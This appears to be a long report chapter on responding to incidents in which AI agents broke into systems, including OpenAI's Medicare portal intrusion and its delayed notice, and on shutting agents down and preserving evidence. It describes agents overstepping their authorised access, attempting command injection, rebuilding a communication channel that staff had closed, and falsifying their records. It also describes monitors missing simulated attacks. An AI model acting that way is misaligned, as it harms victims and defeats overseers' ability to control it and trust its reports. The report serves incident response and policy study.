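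Government inboxes can encourage this mistake. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* explains how to report flaws to the agency, which runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and several other online services. It asks reporters to email a public address with the steps to reproduce the flaw. The agency aims to confirm receipt within five business days and to reply within 21 if it confirms the risk. That is reasonable for a flaw that nobody has used. The page excludes cyber-attacks, which should be reported through a form run by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency.

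The agency also asks reporters not to share the details with anyone else without its written permission. This keeps criminals from learning about a flaw before it is repaired. But if a developer's agents have entered several government websites, following the request literally would prevent the developer from telling the national body that could connect the cases.

The developer also has an interest in how its notice is read. Describing a break-in as the discovery of a vulnerability makes the agent look like a researcher, and a developer that expects lawsuits will word the notice with its lawyers. Its assurance that the agent took nothing important depends on how it reads its own transcripts. The recipient can check this against the server's logs if it still has them.

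The developer can supply evidence that ordinary tipsters lack. Its transcripts should show which files the agent created and which other organisations it tried to enter. A CERT that asks for the transcripts on the first day can skip much of the usual investigation. The developer could help by giving its notice a plain subject line, such as "Our AI agent entered your server without permission on 19 June", and by sending it to the national CERT as well as the victim.

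The developer's own disclosure threshold may determine whether the victim is told about an incident. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided one of its incidents, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, did not meet its criterion for disclosure. The company said the activity "seemed consistent with public access".

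Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, used public records of web scans to trace agents that had probed the same institute and two American organisations in May and June 2026. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents' methods included trying to insert database and system commands into web requests. OpenAI said that much of the activity overlapped with cases already under review. A failed attempt may well do no damage, but the target would want to know about it because the next attempt might succeed.

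### The Medicare portal case

The longest public record of one of these notices comes from Australia. In November 2026 the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them into a timeline. The agent, an internal OpenAI model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products, had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June, it retrieved public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for producing tables and charts.

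Some accounts, including TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), follow Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in dating the incident to 18 June. The dates are consistent because it was still 18 June in California.

Nobody noticed the Medicare incident for weeks. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI began reviewing its agents' past activity, and its security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 a.m. in eastern Australia, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public, apparently the one on the agency's reporting page.

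The email's subject was a security vulnerability. OpenAI wrote that one of its models had "identified a way to make the server carry out instructions" without a private account or password. That sounds like research, but OpenAI went on to disclose that the model had intruded on the server, where it read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. A careful reader could have recognized the intrusion, but the email's wording and address both suggested a routine tip.

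Services Australia's security team found the email at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, during what it called a daily sweep of the inbox. A daily check should have caught it sooner, so Thursday's sweep probably missed the email or did not happen. On Monday 14 September staff began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's security chief gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about a potential vulnerability. Staff confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September.

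The documents show that the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email and four days after staff had confirmed the flaw. The ASD appears to have heard earlier. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that relays reporting by *The Guardian*, says that Services Australia notified the ASD on 15 September. If so, the technical agency knew four days before the officials responsible for coordinating a national response.

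Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that day that the ASD was still investigating.

| Interval | Dates (Australian time) | Length | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, whose agent it was; Services Australia did not notice either |
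| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 35.5 hours | Services Australia |
| First reading to confirmed flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Confirmed flaw to the Prime Minister's office and national cyber bodies | 15 to 19 September | 4 days | Services Australia |
| Those bodies to the public | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Government |

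OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the entry, and the announcement followed 14 days later, for a total of 97 days. OpenAI therefore accounts for most of the delay, but for the first 54 days it did not know what its agent had done. That part of the delay was a failure of monitoring rather than reporting, and Services Australia, which ran the server, also missed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

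The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the incident and Services Australia did not. During that time, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. The delay also did political damage. Bot Mutiny cites a report in *The Guardian* that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

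OpenAI said it had wanted to establish the facts before speaking to the organisations affected. In its statement of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for what its models had done and for how it had responded. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". European law already deals with this problem by splitting the report into stages. Under NIS2, an organisation can send a brief warning on the first day and say that it does not yet know the cause. A developer could likewise send a two-line email to an affected organisation it has no relationship with, and provide the transcripts later.

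The government caused less of the delay, and its published rules explain some of its share. Staff confirmed the flaw on the third business day after the email arrived, which was quick for the public inbox. But OpenAI had reported an intrusion, and staff spent those days checking whether the flaw was real, as they would with any tip. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, 12 days after the company had offered a briefing and a week after staff had confirmed the flaw. If staff had called OpenAI on 11 September, they could have learned when the agent had got in and what it had read. The call might also have led them to involve the other agencies whose websites OpenAI's agents had visited.

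Albanese criticised OpenAI's use of a public inbox, as Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026) reported. The criticism is fair, since OpenAI could have used the ASD's form or telephoned, and Kwon conceded that the company should use "all the right channels". But the inbox existed to receive warnings about Medicare's systems, and an agency that publishes such an address should have staff who can recognise urgent messages and pass them on.

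Doubts about whether the agent had hacked anything came soon after the announcement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. Martin found that, in archived copies of the website, the site's code sent visitors to a guest entrance that required no login. The internal file names that Albanese mentioned might have been in the same public code, and the files the agent wrote to the server might have been chart images, which the portal created whenever someone requested one.

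The email, which became public a few days later, partly resolves these doubts. It describes the model making a server carry out its instructions, listing the server's files and creating a test file, which goes beyond looking at charts. Services Australia's staff had also confirmed a vulnerability. But a website can have both a real flaw and an entrance open to anyone, and neither side had released the agent's activity logs when the doubts arose. What the agent did matters more to the police than to a CERT, because a prosecutor would have to establish that the access was unauthorised, while a CERT would want the flaw closed in either case.

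The CERT would also need to know where the flaw was. The archived code refers to SAS, a commercial data-analysis package that many organisations use. If the flaw was in SAS, other users needed a warning and the vendor needed time to prepare a fix. If it was in the portal's settings, only Services Australia needed to make a repair. A national CERT would routinely ask which it was, but an email to one agency's inbox does not ensure that anyone will.

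On 1 October OpenAI told officials in New South Wales that a model had extracted unpublished fire statistics from a state parks website, probably in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). The company confirmed the incident publicly the next day, and by 6 October it had acknowledged unauthorised access to data on at least five federal and state government websites. The gap between notice and publication had shrunk from two weeks to a day, but the officials still learned of the extraction more than three months after it happened.

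None of the American or European laws described above would clearly have required OpenAI to send any of these emails. SB 53 applied to the company throughout, but the Medicare incident was probably not a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the agent took aggregate statistics. If the portal had belonged to a European ministry, NIS2 might not have required a report either, because the intrusion caused no serious disruption or loss.

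### What the cyber agencies advise

In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on how companies and governments can share information about AI-related security incidents. It lists what a useful report should contain and explains how CISA passes information to those who need it. Sharing under the playbook is voluntary. A developer whose agent had broken into an American company could use it to reach many potential victims through CISA, instead of finding a contact at each one.

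In spring 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand issued joint advice on adopting AI agents. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks, giving an agent only the access its task requires, and having a person approve actions with serious consequences. They also advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan how to contain and undo the damage. The advice is mainly meant to help deployers prevent incidents. It is less useful to a victim that finds a strange entry in its logs, or to a developer that finds someone else's files in a transcript.

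Australia intends to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty. On 10 November, Albanese said that a planned AI law would require developers to alert the government quickly to hacks and other serious incidents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*). OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the parliamentary inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. The government's review of the Medicare case proposed that developers report when their systems act in ways they were not built to. That trigger does not depend on deaths, injuries or large losses, so it would have covered the Medicare incident from the day OpenAI documented it. But developers would still report to the government, so a victim outside government, such as a dental practice, would depend on an official to pass the warning on.

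## Stopping an agent that is still active

Hugging Face ended the July break-in on its own, before anyone knew whose agents were behind it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company closed the flaws that had let the intruder run commands, removed the intruder and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity by the time the two companies' teams made contact. But OpenAI's hacking tests continued until 19 July, six days after the last action in Hugging Face's chronology. During those six days, agents broke further into OpenAI's own network.

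Victims can lock an agent out of their own systems, but the agent may then move to other systems. Only someone who controls the agent's model, the computers it runs on or the services it needs can stop it altogether.

### Who can stop an agent, and how fast

The options below go from quickest and least intrusive to slowest and most intrusive. The times are rough estimates, counted from when someone raises the alarm. A model provider is the company that sells access to a model, usually its developer.

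| Measure | Who can take it | Authority | Time | Evidence at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel credentials, isolate or rebuild machines | Victim | Control of its own systems | Minutes to hours | Memory contents and traces on rebuilt machines |
| Halt the job | Developer or deployer running the agent | Control of its own systems | Minutes to hours | Temporary files and unsaved work |
| Close the account | Model provider | Contract with the customer | Minutes to days | Transcripts, if the provider deletes them with the account |
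| Cut off servers, domain names or payments | Hosting company, domain registry or payment firm | Contract or court order | Hours to weeks | The rented machine's disk, if the host wipes it |
| Seize servers or send commands to infected machines | Police, with a judge's approval | Warrant or injunction | Days to months | The deleted program, unless police copy it first |

A victim can disconnect its own machines without anyone's permission. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists replacing credentials en masse and using servers that staff replace rather than repair among the measures that worked in July. A company has to replace every credential the agent could have read, since one working password may be enough for the agent to return. If responders disconnect a machine but leave it switched on, they shut the agent out and preserve the machine's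 memory for investigators. The victim has no authority outside its own network. Breaking into the machine that an attack comes from would normally violate the CFAA, and in July it would have affected an uninvolved Modal customer.

A developer or deployer that runs the agent on its own computers can end the job within minutes, once somebody decides to. That decision was the weak point in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), an AI monitor now alerts OpenAI's responders to dangerous behaviour, and they must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The rule helps more when responders are unsure what is happening than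 when they are confident but wrong, as they may have been in June.

An off switch also doesn't help if nobody detects the harmful activity. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight every time.

Responders have to stop the agents themselves as well as shut down the channel they are using. OpenAI's engineers said in August that agents had found a way to restore their message board after staff shut it down, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*.

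If a deployer rents the model, the provider can cut the agent off by closing the deployer's account. In the example of the debt-collection firm, this would stop the agent that got into the debtor's bank account and all the firm's other agents on the closed account. Some products allow a narrower response. One from MuleSoft, a Salesforce subsidiary, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. But halting the model does not remove programs the agent has already installed elsewhere. In July, Hugging Face's compromised servers could have kept checking for new commands after the last agent stopped.

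Hosting companies, domain registries and payment firms can usually suspend a customer who breaks their terms, without waiting for a court. But they first have to believe the complaint, which often comes from a stranger, and they may cut off the wrong party. If Modal had closed the account that agents used to attack Hugging Face, it would have punished a customer who was also a victim, even though stopping one exposed program would have been enough. Blocking a payment card is slower, because a rented machine may keep running until the next bill is due.

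### How authorities have stopped botnets

Contracts are not enough when a host refuses to help or harmful software is on thousands of machines. Authorities' experience with this comes mostly from botnets, which are networks of infected computers that someone controls remotely. The owners usually don't know their computers are infected, so nobody can rely on them to act.

The Conficker worm began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Every day the infected machines generated a list of 250 internet domain names and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only a few of those names to take command. The Conficker Working Group, an informal alliance of software companies, researchers and domain registries, set out to register or block each day's names first. The group had no power to compel anyone and relied on voluntary help from national registries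 and from ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names.

The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how the worm's author adapted. From 1 April 2009 a new version generated 50,000 domain names a day, and the working group had less than three weeks to organise blocking in more than 100 countries. It largely succeeded, but ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review* records that nearly a million computers had already received the new version, which could also exchange data directly with other infected machines. Members of the working group believed they had kept the author from taking control of the botnet. They counted the clean-up as their biggest failure, since millions of computers were still infected in 2010. Microsoft had released a repair before the worm appeared, but the group could not make owners fix their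 machines.

In the Coreflood case, a court let the US government send commands to infected computers. The Coreflood program recorded keystrokes to steal bank passwords, and the authorities believed it had infected more than two million computers over nearly a decade. On 12 April 2011 the government seized five command servers and 29 domain names. The program would have kept collecting passwords without them, so a federal judge in Connecticut issued a temporary restraining order that let the government run substitute servers and tell infected computers in the United States to stop the program. Owners could opt out, and the authorities promised not to look at data stored on the computers, according to the US Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*.

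Within ten days, the daily number of signals from infected computers had fallen by nearly 90% in the United States and more than 75% abroad, according to a US government court filing, *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). The substitute servers sent no stop command abroad, so the decline there must have had other causes, which probably also explain much of the American decline. The government pointed out that Coreflood could no longer update itself, which let antivirus companies catch up, and that many owners had learned of the infection.

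The stop command's effect was also temporary, because Coreflood started again whenever the computer restarted. The government planned to uninstall the program only where owners gave written consent. Sending commands to Coreflood worked because the program was old and, unlike many newer botnets, did not check who sent them, according to Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011).

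Until 2016, American judges could generally authorise searches only in their own district, one of 94 in the country. Coppage's *The New Rule 41* describes two exceptions that took effect on 1 December 2016. A judge can now approve a remote search outside the district if someone has used technical means to conceal the computer's location, or if an investigation under the CFAA involves damaged computers in five or more districts. According to the official committee note published by the US Courts, botnets are an example of the second situation, and a single judge could oversee such an investigation.

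The digital rights group CDT (2016) objected that remote searches could affect many innocent people and reach computers abroad without using the treaties that govern requests between countries. The objection about foreign computers is strongest when a computer's location is concealed, because the judge cannot know in advance which country the search will reach.

The FBI went further in April 2021 and deleted files from private servers. Hackers had exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers, to install web shells, small scripts that let them come back later. Owners removed thousands of these, but hundreds remained at the end of March. With a court's approval, the FBI copied one hacking group's remaining web shells, then deleted each one by sending a command to the server through the web shell itself. The FBI did not inform the owners beforehand or ask for their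 consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*.

The FBI tried to notify the owners afterwards by email or through their internet providers. It did not repair the original flaws or look for other malware, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server*. The operation succeeded because each web shell had a known name and location, so the FBI could delete only that file.

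The FBI relied on foreign help to remove PlugX, malware that hackers backed by the Chinese government used for spying. Sekoia, a French security company, had found a way to command infected computers to delete the malware, and French police led an international operation. The FBI first tested the command to make sure it would not disturb a computer's normal functions or collect its contents. Under nine warrants between August 2024 and 3 January 2025, it then deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. The warrants covered only machines in the United States, but PlugX had turned up in more than 170 countries, according to Engadget's *DoJ remotely cleaned thousands of computers infected with Chinese malware*. Other governments had to find their own legal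 basis for cleaning machines on their territory.

### Where agents differ from botnets

Not knowing who operates an agent does not by itself prevent legal action. The Coreflood suit named 13 "John Doe" defendants, and the government served them by email at their last known addresses. None appeared in court to object. Prosecutors could seek a similar order against an agent's unknown operator. A search warrant doesn't need a named defendant, because it is for a place or a machine.

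Private companies can also seek court orders. Sophos reported that Google obtained one requiring internet providers to filter a botnet's traffic, after a judge found no legitimate reason for the defendants to continue. A judge might hesitate longer to block an agent that is also doing lawful work for a customer.

The harder legal problem is that these tools depend on suspected wrongdoing by a person. The Coreflood suit alleged fraud and illegal interception, and a search warrant normally requires good grounds to believe someone has committed a crime. While the operator is unknown, investigators can reasonably suspect a human hacker. If they then find an operator who meant no harm, their grounds for a warrant weaken, but they can ask the operator to stop the agent. An operator who refuses, knowing what the agent is doing, would have trouble later claiming that the damage was an accident.

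Botnets also gave authorities a place to intervene, such as a command server or a list of domain names. An agent that runs on a commercial model offers a better one, because it needs a response from the provider's computers for every step. When the provider stops responding, the agent stops. An agent that runs on a downloaded model needs no outside instructions, and no company can switch the model off remotely. Authorities would have to find the machine and persuade or compel its owner to shut it down. If copies were running with several hosting companies in different countries, authorities would have to do this for every copy, preferably at the same time.

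Remote removal works well on a program that is the same on every machine. Investigators could test the PlugX command before using it, and they knew the exact location of every web shell they deleted. An agent can write a different program for each machine it enters and switch to another method when one fails, so a command that cleans one victim's server might do nothing on the next.

Responders also have less time. The Conficker Working Group knew the date the worm's new version would start generating domain names. In July, OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in well under a day, too fast for most court applications.

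Security practitioners disagree about how much of this is new. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Nextgov/FCW that an agent's break-in would not play out "all that differently" from one by a human at a keyboard, and others interviewed for the article thought existing security practices applied. Human operators adapt too, as Conficker's author did. When the FBI took down a botnet of more than 200,000 devices run by a Chinese company, the operators tried to prevent the takedown and failed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Bernstein's view fits the July case, in which Hugging Face expelled the agents with ordinary measures. It fits less well when responders have to wait for a judge, because an agent can try many more routes in the meantime than a person could.

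Some of these difficulties have already occurred, such as when OpenAI's agents rebuilt a channel that staff had closed. But those agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end their runs once it decided to. An agent that obtains its own machines and runs a downloaded model on them, with no operator to call, is still hypothetical. A human criminal with a capable downloadable model is a nearer prospect. Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future told Axios in July that a "lone operator renting compute by the hour" might soon have abilities like those of OpenAI's agents. Police could treat that person as an ordinary suspect, but they would have no developer to ask for a shutdown.

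### Plans for an agent with no known operator

If nobody claims an agent, responders can still act against it without its operator's help. Victims can isolate their machines, CERTs can warn others, and hosting companies can shut down the machines that attacks come from. But without the operator's records, which might show every copy of the agent, none of them can be sure they have found them all.

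RAND, an American research institute, has studied what governments could do if such an agent spread widely. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. It recommended that developers write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such procedure, but it covers only that company's systems, and governments still have no agreed point at which several small incidents become an emergency.

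In 2025 RAND also ran an exercise four times, with about 50 current and former officials and analysts in all. Participants played members of the US National Security Council after a cyberattack killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading around the world. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants wanted to confront China if it was responsible, but to cooperate with it quickly if the cause was a rogue agent, and thought it would be very hard to do both. They thought the government's ability to shut down selected systems was poor and said it had no plan for doing so.

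The scenario assumed the agents' abilities, so the exercise is evidence of how prepared officials feel, but not of what agents can do. Its finding about attribution is still plausible on a smaller scale, because Hugging Face faced the same uncertainty in July.

China might handle such an event through its existing emergency management framework, which dates from the early 2000s. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes building on that framework and notes that a Chinese standards committee already recognises loss of control as a catastrophic risk. The framework would settle some questions about who is in charge, but officials would still need technical means of stopping the agent.

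The most drastic technical options appear to have serious drawbacks. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers whether one country could shut down the global internet. This would disrupt finance, public safety and other essential services, and it probably would not work completely because the internet has many redundant connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet. Vermeer also examines detonating nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics. Covering a tenth of the world's land could require about 150 detonations, and the explosions might provoke nuclear retaliation. Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a group of data centres might be a better option if authorities could identify specific targets.

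Shutting down the infrastructure an agent runs on could do more harm than the agent. Turning off a large cloud provider to stop OpenAI's agents in July would have cut off many unrelated businesses, perhaps including hospitals. Participants in RAND's exercise thought that isolating possibly compromised data centres was one of the steps worth taking whoever was behind the attack. That is reasonable after 26 deaths, but not after the theft of a few datasets. The participants also asked for better estimates of the side effects of emergency measures and more detail on which infrastructure to disconnect first.

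In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, Axios reports. Authorities could then shut down particular chips by withdrawing their licences, and leave the rest of a data centre running. They would still need to know which chips the agent was using, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to build in the mechanism. Chips already in use without the mechanism would not be affected.

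## Preserving evidence and testing whether it can be trusted

Stopping an agent can destroy the record of what it did. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI replaced the software store that its agents had crashed with a new installation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this repair also cleared the message board that agents had been using inside the store. When Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents had cooperated, they saw only one transcript from before the repair, and they had to ask for it.

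### What to keep and who has it

A court would need evidence of what the agent did, what it had permission to do, and what people at the company knew. The victim usually holds only part of this. The times below are rough because each company decides how long to keep its records. System instructions are the standing instructions a model receives before any particular task.

| Record | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | How soon it can disappear |
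|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the affected systems | Which files the agent opened or changed, and when | Victim | Days to months, as new entries overwrite old ones |
| Memory and disks of affected machines | Programs the agent left behind | Victim | Memory at power-off, disks when staff rebuild the machine |
| Logs of services the agent passed through | The route back to the operator | Hosting, email and storage companies | Minutes to months |
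| Full transcripts | Commands, results and written reasoning | Whoever ran the agent, sometimes the model provider | From the end of the run to years later |
| System instructions and task | What people asked for and what they ruled out | Deployer or user | At the next edit, if nobody saves the old version |
| Model version and settings | Which model acted, and which safeguards were off | Developer | When the developer updates or retires the model |
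| Tool permissions | What the agent could reach, and who allowed it | Deployer | Within hours, when responders cancel access |
| Monitoring alerts | When the company could have noticed | Developer or deployer | Weeks to months |
| Staff messages about known risks | What particular people knew | Developer or deployer | Hours to years, since some chat programs delete automatically |

Records of an agent's tool permissions are easy to lose because cancelling its access is one of the first things responders should do. They can export the list first, which takes a few minutes. Staff messages are the most sensitive records and probably the most useful to a prosecutor. In the OpenAI case, messages sent around the time of the 27 June alarm could show whether the staff who let the test continue knew that agents were getting out.

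Developers also have to decide what to do with the model. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" its research model after the incident. Encryption keeps a dangerous model from causing more harm and should preserve it for a later investigation. But while the restriction lasts, nobody can use the model to test an explanation of what happened. Transcripts need similar protection because they may contain passwords and private files that the agent stole.

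### Preservation demands and subpoenas

In August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and information, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). They also asked OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show they were under control, and not to punish employees who reported wrongdoing. Protecting those employees also helps preserve evidence, since outsiders often don't know which records exist until someone inside tells them.

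The attorneys general announced the letter on 3 August, four weeks after OpenAI cleared the first message board. A letter like this works mainly by making later deletions hard to excuse, since it is not a court order. If a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent in a civil case, a federal judge can tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Clearing the board in July would probably not meet either test, because OpenAI was trying to fix a broken service.

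Federal law gives investigators a stronger tool against companies that provide communications or cloud computing to customers. A government agency can, without a judge's approval, require such a company to keep the records it already has for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. An investigator could have used this in July to make Modal keep its records of the customer program that the agents had taken over. The law fits a developer's records of its own internal tests less well, since no customer was involved.

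To read preserved records, investigators need consent, a subpoena or, for the contents of a customer's private communications, normally a warrant. An American company can't refuse a subpoena on the grounds that its records would incriminate it, although an individual sometimes can. A company can withhold its lawyers' advice, and companies often try to extend this protection to reports by security firms that their lawyers hired, but in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over such a report about a data breach. Investigators also depend on the company to find everything the subpoena covers, and California has accused OpenAI of withholding records.

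### When the records are abroad

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime with more than 75 member countries, lets police in one member country ask another to preserve computer data quickly. The data must be kept for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. Each member runs a 24-hour contact point. The treaty deals well with the risk of deletion, but the formal request can still take months, and China and Russia are not members.

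The US CLOUD Act of 2018 offers a faster route to the data. It requires companies under American jurisdiction to produce customer data that they control, even if they store it abroad. It also lets foreign police send orders directly to American companies if their country has an agreement with the US, as Britain and Australia have. But these orders may not target American citizens or companies. In the Medicare case, Australian police could have used such an order to get an Australian customer's data from an American cloud provider. If OpenAI was the suspect, the police would have needed to go through the US Justice Department, unless the company gave them its transcripts voluntarily.

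Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence regulation has allowed a prosecutor in one EU country to order a service provider in another to produce data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A separate order can require the provider to preserve data for 60 days, which can be extended by 30. Companies outside the EU that offer covered services in the EU must name a representative to receive these orders. The regulation covers services through which people communicate or store and process data. A customer's agent sessions would fit this definition, but a developer could argue that its own tests are not a service to anyone.

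### Proving that a file has not changed

Investigators must be able to show who held a piece of evidence at every stage and that nobody altered it. Lawyers call this the chain of custody. For digital files, it relies on hashing, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short value. Anyone can repeat the calculation later and compare the results to check whether the file has changed.

Suppose the dental practice from the earlier example finds the entry "03:12 read 41 files" in its log. A simple hash could multiply the first digit by one, the second by two and so on, then add up the results. The digits 0, 3, 1, 2, 4 and 1 give 0 + 6 + 3 + 8 + 20 + 6 = 43. If someone later changes 41 files to 14, the total becomes 46 instead of 43, which shows that the entry was edited.

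| When | Who has the file | What they do | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:10 | The practice's technician | Copies the log, calculates the hash and signs a note of both | 43 |
| Monday, 14:00 | Police officer | Takes the copy and recalculates | 43 |
| Thursday, 10:30 | Laboratory analyst | Recalculates, then works on a second copy | 43 |
| At the trial | Laboratory analyst | Recalculates the hash of the stored copy | 43 |

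A forger could easily defeat this simple sum by making two changes that cancel out. Investigators instead use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 64-character value. Changing a single letter in a file gives a completely different value, and nobody has published a way to construct two different files with the same value.

A hash can only reveal changes made to a file after the hash was calculated. If an agent had edited the practice's log on Sunday night, a hash calculated on Monday would match the false version.

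This limit matters for Hugging Face's evidence. Schneier quotes the company as saying it retrieved some of the agents' logs from that same program during its "counter-intervention" to stop them. The agents could run any command there as administrator, so they could have altered the logs before Hugging Face copied them. A court would want to know who permitted the copying and whether anyone hashed the files when they were copied. American courts don't usually exclude evidence just because a private company obtained it improperly, but they might if the company was acting for the police.

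Hugging Face reduced the risk of relying on altered logs by matching the actions in them with records from its own servers. The agents would have had to falsify both sets of records consistently to mislead the company.

### Reading 17,000 events with AI

The attack log was too long for a small team to read by hand in the time available, so Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents built a timeline, listed the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company said this took hours instead of the usual days.

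Hugging Face first tried to investigate the intrusion with leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an article by the Italian IT company noze, names the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

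Wijk and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI, where filters against hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI switched the filters off for them. A police laboratory could ask a provider for the same exception, but it should do so before it has an urgent case. Without that exception, it needs a suitable model on its own machines.

The agents had encoded much of their traffic, so a simple scan of the logs missed most of the secrets. According to noze, it recovered only 25% of those that Hugging Face later found by reconstructing the agents' key. An investigator who had saved the scan results and discarded the raw logs would have lost the rest.

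### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had far more material than Hugging Face did. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and a copy of the agents' message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

Their report shows how much can depend on who selects the evidence. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether these were enough, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of them. A more detailed search by OpenAI found six.

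For the last visit, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a simpler selection rule, which included any agent that had used the board during the attack. The investigators repeated the test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages. They learned only on this visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their records. Police could use the same test whenever a company hands over only some of its files, provided they have a second set of records to sample from.

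OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the agents' later break-in to its own research network. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* points out that no one independent has examined the events of 19 July, when that break-in peaked. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest of the more than 100 in their private report. They could not recheck some details after leaving the building. A court could demand the original files, and some reformers want a permanent independent investigator with similar powers.

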